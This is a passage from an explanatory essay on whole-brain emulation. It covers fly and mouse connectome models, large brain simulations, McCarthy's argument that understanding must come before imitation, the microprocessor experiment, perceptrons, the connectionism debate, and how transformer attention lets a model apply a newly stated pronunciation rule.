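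The other is a model that Janelia researchers presented at the Society for Neuroscience's meeting in November 2026. According to 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, the researchers reconstructed a fly's body from high-resolution images and connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while it was walking forwards made it turn.

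The second test is better because it checks whether the neurons cause the turn as well as accompany it. But this is a machine-learning model, and a network trained to move a body can compensate for the wrong wiring. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, got a virtual fly to walk realistically with a worm's connectome instead of its own. The comparison with living flies' neurons therefore matters more than the realistic walk. Vazquez (2026), in *Crean una mosca virtual que camina y gira gracias al mapa*, reports that the Janelia team has not yet released the model or published a paper, and expects some of its predictions to be wrong.

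### Mice and human-scale models

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest dense map of one covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal, so this is one of the few cases where data on wiring and activity come from the same brain. By January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry neurons' output.

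Simulations are much larger than the maps of neural connections. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese collaborators reported a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They used statistics on cell types and on which regions connect, because no map of the individual connections in the whole mouse cortex exists. A run on that scale tests the software and the computer, and gives researchers a framework to fill in as data arrive.

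This is even more true of the human-scale models. Japanese researchers simulated a human-sized cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Their model had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. They knew the thickness of the layers and the density of the cells, and assigned connections at random, with probabilities that depended on distance. As a test, they simulated a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene, and the output neurons fired at rates within the range measured in animals. Each second of brain activity took 578 seconds to simulate.

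The Digital Twin Brain, by Lu and colleagues in China, has 86 billion neurons, as many as a person, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The researchers used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each 3-millimetre cube contains and how strongly the cubes connect with each other, but everything else within a cube is a guess. They then adjusted the model until it reproduced one person's functional MRI scans, which measure blood flow instead of spikes. The match was close, with a correlation of 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex, but these figures partly measure how well the fitting worked. A real human neocortex alone is estimated to have around 164 trillion synapses, more than three times as many as the entire model.

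So a program can have as many simulated neurons as a human brain but reproduce less of that brain's causal workings than Shiu's model does of a fly's. By the definitions above, the human-scale models are simulations, but very limited ones.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, with a supercomputer from IBM. He wanted to reconstruct a rodent's brain in biological detail as a step towards a human one. The Swiss government provided most of the funding, roughly 20 million francs a year in its later phases, and the project ended in December 2024.

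Markram's team began before anyone could map large pieces of cortex, so they had to infer the wiring. They placed 60 types of cell in a virtual block of rat cortex at the densities anatomists had measured, and gave each cell a realistic branching shape. The program put possible synapses wherever two cells' branches came close enough, then deleted most of them until the totals matched real tissue. The team adjusted the ion channels until each type of cell behaved as it does in a dish. The last major model had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

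The team tested the model by reproducing laboratory experiments. When they imitated the signals from a moving whisker, the activity resembled recordings from living animals within milliseconds. By switching off chosen neurons, they could also reproduce the results of similar experiments on real neurons. However, some of the test data came from the part of the cortex that mainly handles whiskers, while the model was meant to represent a different part.

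The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac made a more basic criticism, that the result was a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense" and not one that anyone had measured. This matters if an animal's knowledge lies in the particular pattern of its connections. A trained chess program would no longer play chess if its connections were shuffled, even if their statistics stayed the same. Blue Brain produced open software and a useful account of how a typical piece of cortex might work, but its method couldn't have reproduced any actual rat's abilities.

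In 2009 Markram told a TED audience that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as a flagship research programme, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. In 2014 several hundred neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project. They objected to how Markram and his colleagues ran it and to the removal of much of its experimental research on cognition, and many thought it was far too early to simulate a human brain. After a mediator largely agreed with the critics, the project replaced its leadership and shifted its emphasis from simulating a brain to building tools for brain research.

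The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, of which the EU provided €406 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, computers with brain-like circuits, and models that may help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures. It didn't simulate a human brain in anything like the detail Markram had promised, fairly clearly because of a lack of data. Computers can simulate far more neurons than anyone has data for.

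### From a fly to a human being

A human brain has 86 billion neurons and the male fly's nervous system has 166,700, so the ratio is about 516,000 to one. The cost of mapping has fallen a long way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, in 2025 dollars, that the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on zebrafish costs about $100. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030. FlyWire's 33 person-years for 139,255 neurons come to about 4,200 neurons per person-year, and its proofreading rate can be applied to other brains in the same way:

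| | Neurons | Cost at $100 each | Cost at $1 each | Proofreading at FlyWire's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male fly | 166,700 | $17 million | $170,000 | 40 person-years |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $70 million | 17,000 person-years |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion | 20 million person-years |

The mouse figure agrees with an independent estimate. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, which estimated that imaging a mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million and that correcting the software's mistakes (proofreading) would cost $7–21 billion.

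The table is probably too optimistic for a human brain, because human neurons are bigger and have more complicated shapes. Experts proofreading a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, compared with about 19 minutes for a fly neuron. The first release contained 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000. At 3.5 hours per neuron, proofreading a human brain would take around 150 million person-years.

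A human connectome will be possible only if software learns to trace neurons almost without human help. The projection that the cost per neuron will fall to $1 by 2030 assumes that it will. That cost fell about 165-fold in the four decades after the worm connectome, and would have to fall another hundredfold in five years. That isn't absurd, because tracing shapes through images is the sort of work AI has been improving at fastest, and recent methods have already cut some kinds of error by a factor of ten or more. Researchers are also trying to give each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, so that software can match up the broken pieces.

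Even with free proofreading, imaging the brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the images would fill at least a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Running the finished model would be easier. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 billion billion operations a second, with memory and the links between processors as the main bottlenecks.

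Recording doesn't scale in the same way. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't follow single neurons much more than a millimetre below the surface, and most of a human brain is deeper than that. Experimenters also can't alter people's genes to make their neurons glow, or fill a healthy person's head with electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. Researchers would therefore have to work out the missing numbers for a human emulation from anatomy, using rules that predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, molecules and connections. They hope to learn these rules from worms, fish and flies, where they can measure both the anatomy and the activity, but they have not yet succeeded even in these animals.

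## Must a brain be understood before it can be imitated?

The scientists who map and model flies are copying nervous systems that nobody fully understands. McCarthy's account of the biological route leaves no room for this, because he assumed that people would have to find out how the brain thinks before they could make a machine do the same. In his paper about the race, McCarthy argued roughly as follows:

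1. If people understood enough about how the human intellect works, they could simulate it.
2. They can't observe themselves or each other well enough to see directly how it works.
3. They can therefore find out only through success in psychology and neurophysiology, in both theory and experiment.
4. So imitating the brain's function has to wait for that success.

The second step is hard to dispute. Newell and Simon learned a lot by having students talk aloud as they worked, but a student who says she is swapping two terms usually can't say what made her notice that swapping would help.

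The weak point is the inference to the fourth step. In the first step, understanding is *sufficient* for imitation, but the conclusion follows only if it is *necessary*. Someone who understood yeast could work out how to make bread rise, but people baked bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. McCarthy needed a further premise, that nobody can imitate the brain's function without understanding how the intellect works, and he gave no argument for it.

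In a footnote, McCarthy said he thought brain scans would help AI only once they showed what goes on inside an area of the brain during mental arithmetic. This suggests that he had in mind an understanding of the steps the brain takes. The scans of his day could show where in the brain a person adds 47 and 38, but to write a program that adds as she does, a programmer needs to know whether she carries the one or rounds 38 up to 40 and subtracts 2.

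### Parts, wiring and computation

Understanding a brain might mean knowing how its parts behave, how they are connected, or what they compute. A small circuit shows how different these can be. It has two inputs, a and b, and five units. Each unit outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

| Unit | Where its two inputs come from |
|---|---|
| 1 | a and b |
| 2 | a and unit 1 |
| 3 | b and unit 1 |
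| 4 | unit 2 and unit 3 |
| 5 | unit 1, twice |

The rule describes the parts, and the table is a tiny connectome. If a and b are both 1, unit 1 gives 0, so units 2 and 3 each give 1, unit 4 gives 0 and unit 5 gives 1. A programmer can work out the other three combinations of inputs the same way, and the copy will always give the right outputs.

The programmer can copy this circuit using only the rule and the table, and may never notice that it does addition. If unit 5 is the twos column and unit 4 the ones column, the example above is 1 + 1 = 10, which is two in binary. Someone who knows this can build an adder in dozens of other ways, or out of gears.

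McCarthy's unstated premise is true of psychological imitation, such as Newell and Simon's, because nobody can program steps of reasoning they don't know. But a researcher who simulates a brain neuron by neuron seems to need only the rule and the table.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's objection

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued in detail that researchers could emulate a brain with a database of low-level facts about it and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. They would not need to know why a piece of cortex is organized in a particular way. Sandberg and Bostrom thought people might learn everything about the components without finding out how these produce intelligence.

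Their example was a theory that the brain links the features of an object, such as its colour and shape, by making neurons fire in a common rhythm. If the theory is right and the rhythm arises from the properties of the neurons, a correct simulation of those neurons will produce the rhythm, whether or not the programmers have heard of the theory.

Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that nobody could achieve brain emulation "without some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to recognize which data are relevant and some knowledge of higher-level phenomena to test the result. They expected the understanding required to fall far short of a full explanation of thought. How much is needed depends on how hard it is to choose the right details and to recognize a correct copy.

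### A chip copied from photographs

An experiment on a computer chip shows the difference between copying and understanding more clearly than any experiment on a brain could. The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, and the nearly identical 6507 was the processor in the Atari games console. Enthusiasts dissolved a chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced all 3,510 transistors and the wires between them, using software and their own eyes. They then wrote a simulator that computes the voltage on every wire, and it could run the original games.

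Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated this simulation as an animal with three behaviours: starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at once, at about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and damage the chip however they liked. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience and compared the results with what electrical engineers know about the chip.

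The researchers removed one transistor at a time, much as biologists study a brain by observing the effects of injuries to its parts. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred were the most interesting, because removing one stopped some games but not others. A careless researcher might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specific to that game, but it really does some small job, such as part of an addition, that the other games don't use while starting up.

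The other methods also gave results that looked like neuroscience findings. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into several types, although physically there is only one. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those of a brain. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. This finding was real but fell far short of the textbook account, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to an adder.

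Jonas and Kording were testing data analysis, not McCarthy's argument, but their study bears on it. The simulator shows that people can copy an information-processing machine from its parts and wiring alone, while the analysis shows that observing everything that happens inside a machine may not reveal what it computes. What McCarthy asked for in his footnote is therefore necessary but may be far from sufficient.

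The comparison makes brain emulation look easier than it is, though. Jonas and Kording point out that a transistor's response to its inputs is fixed and known, while neurons are noisy and far more complicated. The people who copied the chip also knew which details to ignore, because engineers had designed it so that only the pattern of on and off matters. They could tell whether the copy worked because they knew what Donkey Kong is supposed to look like.

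### Which details matter?

A chip is easy to copy because it has what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. What happens at a larger scale doesn't depend on the details at a much smaller one, so a model can leave those details out. An engineer can predict a laser's beam without tracking each atom in the laser. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because small eddies can change large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that if the brain lacks it too, emulating the brain is infeasible.

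Natural selection did not require the brain's large-scale workings to be independent of its small-scale physical details. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a cautionary example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip, keeping the versions that were best at telling two tones apart. The winning circuit worked well, but it depended on some cells with no wired path to the output. Those cells must have affected the others through some physical side effect of the chip, which a copy made from the wiring diagram would have left out.

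Brains have features that are just as easy to miss. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid that food in future, but not if the sickness comes after a few minutes or a few days. Biologists have found a likely mechanism, in which a new taste starts two chemical changes in certain neurons, one wearing off after about three hours and the other after about eight. Researchers who measured only how those neurons respond to the last few seconds of input would miss these changes. Biologists knew to look for an effect lasting several hours because they already knew what the animal learns.

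Someone copying a brain can make up for some ignorance of how it works by including more detail. The participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop mostly thought that a human emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemistry inside each cell. The report's estimates of the computing power required run from 10¹⁸ operations a second for spiking neurons to 10²⁵ for the chemistry, so not knowing which details matter could multiply the computation by roughly ten million. Better computers could eventually handle that, but they couldn't supply facts that nobody had recorded. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later learns it should have stained for one more molecule has to start again with a different brain.

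By 2025 the question was still open. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists among the unknowns which structures are essential and how much data is enough, and recommends settling these questions in animals with fewer than a million neurons before moving to mammals. Experimenters can do much of this without a theory of intelligence, by leaving something out of a model and seeing whether it still works, but they need a reliable way to tell whether it does.

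### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Behaving like the original is poor evidence that a copy is right. Tuthill, Bing Wen Brunton and other colleagues at the University of Washington built the virtual fly that walked with a worm's connectome to demonstrate this. According to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton posted the work two weeks after Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. *eLife* published the work with its reviewers' comments in August 2026.

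The model combined a physical simulation of a fly's body with two networks. One network had 302 units, with fixed connections taken from the worm *C. elegans*. The other was an ordinary neural network that translated the fly's sensations into inputs for the worm's neurons, and their activity into leg movements. The team trained the ordinary network by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error that rewards success, until the body reproduced recorded movements of real flies. The simulated fly walked convincingly, although the worm's nervous system did not evolve to control legs.

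Since all the learning took place in the added network, the team suggested that a randomly connected network in the middle would have done equally well. The reviewers of Tuthill's paper complained that nobody had run that comparison. One also pointed out that worms move by rhythmic bending, so their wiring may supply a useful rhythm for walking, which would make the worm's connectome less irrelevant than it seemed. Another reviewer asked how the researchers would have recognized a meaningless model if they hadn't deliberately built one.

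Even without the missing comparison, the demonstration shows that realistic walking proves little about the wiring inside a trained model. The chip simulator also behaved like its original, but nobody had trained it to do so. It could run the games because of its wiring, so they are good evidence that the wiring was right.

Researchers therefore need tests that a wrong model would fail. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose using tests of function to decide how much biological detail an emulation needs. For an emulation of a particular person, one of Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria is that people who knew her can't distinguish its answers from hers. Her friends can judge this because they know what she would say, even if they don't know how her brain produces it. But a good imitator might also pass, so it would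 be safer to check the emulation's internal workings as well, for example by silencing a group of simulated neurons and seeing whether the effect matches that of a similar brain injury.

### A fly that nobody trained

An experiment from October 2026 supplies the kind of comparison that *eLife*'s reviewers wanted. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) took the wiring of the 172,433 neurons in a female fly's brain and nerve cord, and gave every neuron the same simple equation and settings that Shiu had used. They put the network in a simulated body without training anything. One fixed rule converted smells and approaching objects into sensory neuron activity, and a second converted leg motor neuron activity into steps.

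Twenty simulated flies, each with different random inputs, walked through nine arenas with 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls. These are the average results:

| Version | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron keeping its number and signs of connections | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11% |
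| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| The same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The rewired fly had the same neurons, body and rules, so the difference must come from which neuron connects to which. When the researchers added a rule by which a dopamine signal weakens certain synapses, the fly learned to turn away from an odour it had previously approached. This is the best evidence so far that Sandberg and Bostrom were right about small brains. Much of the fly's ability to find food came from its parts and wiring, without anyone programming a search strategy.

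The researchers still used knowledge of brain function at several points. Their rule for controlling the legs based the sharpness of the fly's turns partly on the output of the mushroom body, because earlier experiments had shown that some of its output neurons promote approach and others avoidance. Without that knowledge, they would have needed another way to connect the network to the body.

Minnick and colleagues also knew that in a real fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells respond to an odour. In the model, 68 per cent responded, whichever odour it was, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. The researchers traced this to one class of excitatory cell, and when they cut the effect of its synapses to 15 per cent, the share of active cells fell to a realistic level. They could not have learned from the wiring diagram that 68 per cent was wrong. The simulated fly's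 success at finding odours could not have shown it either, because more activity on one side turned the simulated body away from that side, while a real fly turns towards it.

### Are neurons interchangeable?

Identical neurons worked better than they should have if the details of nerve cells were crucial to behaviour. McCarthy had a reason to think that, in one sense, those details aren't crucial. In his 1974 reply to Lighthill, he explained why AI researchers and physiologists had little to say to each other about single cells. He credited Minsky's 1954 thesis with showing that almost any proposed model of the neuron is a universal computing element, meaning that enough of them, suitably connected, can carry out any computation. He concluded that the structure of the neuron has no connection with "what higher level processes are possible".

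As the five-unit circuit shows, learning that a brain consists of McCulloch–Pitts neurons rules out no theory of how people think. If a neuron has two inputs of strength −1 and a threshold of −1, its total is 0 when neither input is on, −1 when one is, and −2 when both are, so it fires unless both are on. Engineers can build any logical circuit from such neurons, including an adder. By feeding outputs back as inputs, they can also build memories and eventually a whole processor. A brain made of these units might therefore use logic, pictures, or something nobody has thought of.

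This is a mathematical claim about what is possible, and no discovery about real neurons has overturned it. But it leaves open how many units a computation needs and how long it takes, and a brain has to fit in a skull and react in time to escape a predator. It also depends on the builder being free to choose the wiring, whereas someone copying a brain has to accept wiring that evolved to suit particular cells.

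The untrained fly simulation replaces every cell with a standard one, which worked for some jobs but caused others to fail. Minnick and colleagues set the criteria for success in advance, then tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew. Seven passed. The pathway for an escape jump failed at its last step, where the real fly relies mainly on an electrical connection that the map doesn't include. It worked when the researchers added that connection by hand. The software that predicts neurotransmitters had also misclassified an important inhibitory neuron as excitatory.

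McCarthy's point therefore supports the programming route more than careless copying. It also explains why he wanted psychology as well as neurophysiology. If cells are compatible with any theory of thinking, studying cells alone won't show which theory is true. In the same review, McCarthy expected more contact between the fields once physiologists could compare their data with models of higher functions. He made much the same demand in his later footnote.

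### Would partial understanding give AI first?

Even if copying a brain doesn't require a theory of intelligence, people might discover one along the way and use it before they finish the copy. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that emulation would need very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". But he thought work on emulation would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a brain. The 2008 report had already suggested how this might happen. If researchers could efficiently simulate the small circuits of the cortex and their learning rules, they might have a general learning system, and much of the reason for emulating brains would disappear.

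In Brain Inspired's podcast interview *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, Byrnes complains that people who put human-level AI centuries away are asking how long it will take to understand the brain completely, rather than "well enough" to build AI that works in a similar way. An aircraft designer has to know how a wing produces lift, but does not have to explain every feature of a bird.

The genome partly supports this. People have only about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and these have to build the liver and the toes as well as the brain. The plan for a brain that can learn must therefore be much simpler than the wiring of an adult brain that has learned. Someone building brain-like AI needs something like the plan, while someone emulating a brain needs the finished wiring of at least one.

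This is a serious drawback for people who hope that emulations would be safer than other kinds of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that the case for promoting emulation depends partly on how much one worries about neuromorphic AI.

In their microprocessor study, Jonas and Kording had a perfect copy of the chip and unlimited data, and still didn't recover its design. Brain mappers might likewise end up with working models but no general principle to borrow. But a working model is much easier to experiment on than an animal, and researchers have already learned from one. They pared a simulated fly's nerve cord down to a rhythm circuit of three neurons, which a person can understand and an engineer could use.

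Bostrom's prediction that AI would come before human brain emulation looks safe, since AI is now far ahead. His reason for it looks weaker, because today's leading systems are based on simplified model neurons that are decades old and owe little to recent maps of brains.

### Working up from the worm

Kording has since argued for building the copy first and looking for the explanation afterwards. Neuroscientists usually observe an effect, propose an explanation and test it. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, think this works badly in a system with hundreds of regions, thousands of cell types and perhaps millions of types of molecule, because almost every hypothesis will be wrong. They would rather measure the building blocks and their interactions, then build a simulation from those measurements.

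They want to start with *C. elegans*. They would activate its neurons one at a time, or in small groups, and record how all the others respond. They would then preserve the same worm, map its wiring and molecules, and repeat the procedure on many worms. From these data they hope to learn how a neuron's molecules determine its behaviour. To test the model, they would remove an ion channel or stimulate a neuron in the simulation, do the same to a living worm, and compare the results. The digital sphinx would very likely fail this test. The plan also avoids two weaknesses of earlier worm models, which combined data from different animals and borrowed missing values from other species.

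Boyden and Körding compare their hopes with the history of the microchip, which became possible once physicists understood how electrons behave in materials like silicon. The comparison works less well than they suggest. Physics explained the parts, but engineers also needed logic and the idea of a stored program to know what to build from them. Those ideas came from people studying computation, such as Turing and von Neumann. Someone copying a brain can do without such knowledge of what to build only because a working brain already exists.

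### The argument that survives

For imitation of human psychology, McCarthy's argument stands as he gave it, because nobody can write down a way of thinking before finding out what it is. For simulating a brain, he needs a weaker premise and gets a weaker conclusion:

1. To copy a brain's function, researchers must know how its parts behave, how they are connected, and which details they can leave out. They must also know enough about what the original does to recognize a wrong copy.
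2. People can't learn most of this by observing themselves or each other in ordinary life.
3. So simulating the brain has to wait for success in neurophysiology, with some help from psychology in testing the result. It doesn't have to wait for a theory of how intelligence works.

This requirement is still hard to meet, and nobody has fully met it even for the worm. But it differs from the one in McCarthy's footnote. A scan that revealed the steps of mental arithmetic would greatly help someone writing a program that does sums as people do, whereas someone copying the brain would gain more from a way to judge a synapse's strength by its appearance under a microscope.

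## Why did McCarthy doubt neural networks, and was he right?

McCarthy thought imitating the brain would be slow because brains are hard to observe. He had different doubts about AI researchers' neural networks, which copy very little of a brain and are open to inspection. He complained that the networks he had seen couldn't represent how separate things are related, or use a new fact without more training. He wrote this in 1987, when neural networks had just come back into fashion after nearly twenty years.

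### Rosenblatt's perceptron and the exclusive-or

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, suspected that intelligent behaviour was too hard to write down as rules. In the late 1950s he built the perceptron, a machine meant to learn such behaviour instead. Light sensors sent signals to a layer of simple units, which passed signals on to a deciding unit. When the machine misclassified a pattern, a procedure adjusted the connections to the deciding unit. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, tell the story in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) and quote Rosenblatt's boast that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

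In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran a rival laboratory at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can't do. The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ, so to compute exclusive-or it has to meet four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
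| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No connection strengths satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any.

Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One unit computes "or" and another computes "and". The output unit subtracts the second result from the first and fires if the difference is at least 1. It fires when one input is on, because 1 − 0 = 1, but not when both are on, because 1 − 1 = 0.

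Minsky and Papert's proofs covered only machines with a single layer of adjustable connections. Near the end of the book they gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to more layers would be sterile. Dreyfus and Dreyfus complain that the book's mathematical part left out Rosenblatt's chapters on machines with several layers, and that most of the field treated the opinion as a proven result.

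### Two camps and one source of money

*One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988), in the same 1988 issue of *Daedalus*, told the history as a fairy tale about two sisters, one who builds models of the mind from neurons and one who builds them from programs. They get on well until a rich lord arrives, who stands for the Defense Department's research agency. The programming sister then sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival. Papert admitted to "some hostility" and said that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money and effort going into practical applications of networks that they thought misguided. But he insisted that they had mainly wanted to find out which tasks suited perceptrons, and that more than half the book was about surprising things perceptrons *can* do. For example, a small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, though it takes a very large one to tell whether a figure is all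 in one piece.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought the book succeeded so completely because its readers already believed that thinking means manipulating symbols. By 1970, they wrote, research on networks had shrunk to "a few lonely, underfunded efforts", although both camps had solved only easy problems and made wild promises. They were not neutral, because Hubert Dreyfus had been predicting the failure of symbolic AI since the 1960s. They conceded that the book also succeeded because networks needed an enormous amount of calculation to distinguish horizontal lines from vertical ones, while symbolic programs were proving theorems, which most people assumed was harder and more important.

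The revival came in 1986 with *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues. It popularized a way of training the units in the middle layers by working backwards from the error at the output. The book sold 6,000 copies on its first day. One of its networks needed 2,232 repetitions of the training cycle to learn exclusive-or. Papert, unimpressed, pointed out that the new demonstrations would have run on the computers of 1970, and he and Minsky warned that networks that could solve toy problems would do badly on larger ones. Their worry was reasonable at the time, but it proved wrong, because networks became really useful only when developers made them very large.

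### The butler's pantry

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the physicist and cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) offered the revived movement a theory. He proposed a level of explanation between neurons and symbols, at which many small numerical quantities together represent one concept. The journal published comments from other researchers, including McCarthy.

In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a draft of his comment, McCarthy (1987) thought a level below symbols was plausible enough to explore, but found it "somewhat implausible" that the networks of the day modelled it. He was exploring the opposite conjecture, that a programmer could produce even creativity with symbols alone. He didn't argue for this, and nobody has yet shown it to be true or false. He limited his challenges to what a network ends up knowing and left aside how it learns. In notes at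 the end of the draft, he also wondered how a network gets a goal, since people seemed to have done much of the setup so far.

McCarthy's first example was a network by Rumelhart, Smolensky and others that classified rooms from features such as whether the room has a stove. He called these predicates unary because each describes a single object. But a butler's pantry is defined by its position between the kitchen and the dining room, and a small windowless room that adjoins only a bedroom is a closet. If two such rooms had identical shelves, the network would receive the same input for both and have to give the same answer, however long anyone trained it. McCarthy suspected that its builders would have to start again with an entirely different network and that the old one would have "no salvage value". He made the same complaint about the elaboration tolerance of most logical programs, including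 his own.

McCarthy compared the fault to that of 1950s pattern recognition. Vision researchers at Stanford and MIT tried to get away from it in the 1960s, adopting the slogan "description, not mere discrimination". To pick up a connecting rod, a robot needs to know where the rod is and which way it points, as well as that the picture contains one. McCarthy thought a system working below the level of symbols could very likely work out all of this.

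### How to pronounce Q

His other example was NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained to read English aloud by adjusting about 20,000 connection strengths. People's ability to read aloud may also lie in a large number of synapses that have changed over years. But if you tell an English speaker that Q stands for a "ch" sound and X for "sh" in the spelling of Chinese names used in the People's Republic, she can immediately apply this to Chinese names in an English text. McCarthy thought she clearly didn't do this by instantly adjusting thousands of synapses, and he asked how a connectionist would build a NETtalk that could be told things.

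Smolensky conceded most of the first point. McCarthy's comments seemed "to be on target", he wrote, because researchers were already struggling to represent the bare task and had to scrap the model if the task became slightly harder. But he denied that networks were limited to unary features. A network could have units that stood for combinations, such as a particular room filling a particular role in a relation, and its builders could train it on whole arrangements of rooms.

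On Q and X, Smolensky proposed that people have two systems, both made of networks. An intuitive one, like NETtalk, reads ordinary English, and a slower one interprets rules that the person has consciously learned. When the intuitive system meets "Qin", it fails to settle on a pronunciation, which gives the rule interpreter time to act. With practice, the intuitive system gradually learns the rule. One of his testable predictions was that people would make many more mistakes if told to pronounce T as D, because T already has a perfectly good English sound. Storing the rule would still require the interpreter to change many connections at once, and he admitted that nobody knew whether this would work.

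In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), McCarthy objected that the answer didn't cover words that look English but take a foreign pronunciation in context, such as the Chinese surname He. The intuitive system would immediately read it as the pronoun, so the rule interpreter would never be used. McCarthy also denied that spreading information over many connections was important in itself. An ordinary computer could run Lisp with a holographic memory, in which no instruction has its own location, without changing its programs.

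### What attention does with a new fact

Today's language models can use McCarthy's rule about Q without changing any connection strengths. They do this with a method called attention, which became the main component of language models after Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017.

A model first turns each piece of text, roughly a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers. In an attention layer, it multiplies each list by three sets of trained connection strengths to get three new lists, which researchers call the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query q of the piece it is working on, i, with the key k of each piece j up to that point:

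score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and d is the length of the lists. Next the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives each piece a share between 0 and 1. Finally it multiplies each piece's value by its share, adds up the results, and passes the sum on.

Suppose the prompt gives the sounds of Q and X and then asks how to say Qin. When the model reaches Qin, let the score be 4 for the piece that gives Q's sound, 1 for the piece that gives X's, and 0 for one other piece. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, e¹ about 2.7 and e⁰ exactly 1, the shares are roughly 94, 5 and 2 per cent, and "ch" dominates the result. If someone swaps the two sounds in the prompt, the same connection strengths will pass on "sh". (A real model does many such calculations in each of dozens of layers,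 and needs at least two steps for this job, one to mark "ch" as belonging to Q and one to retrieve it.)

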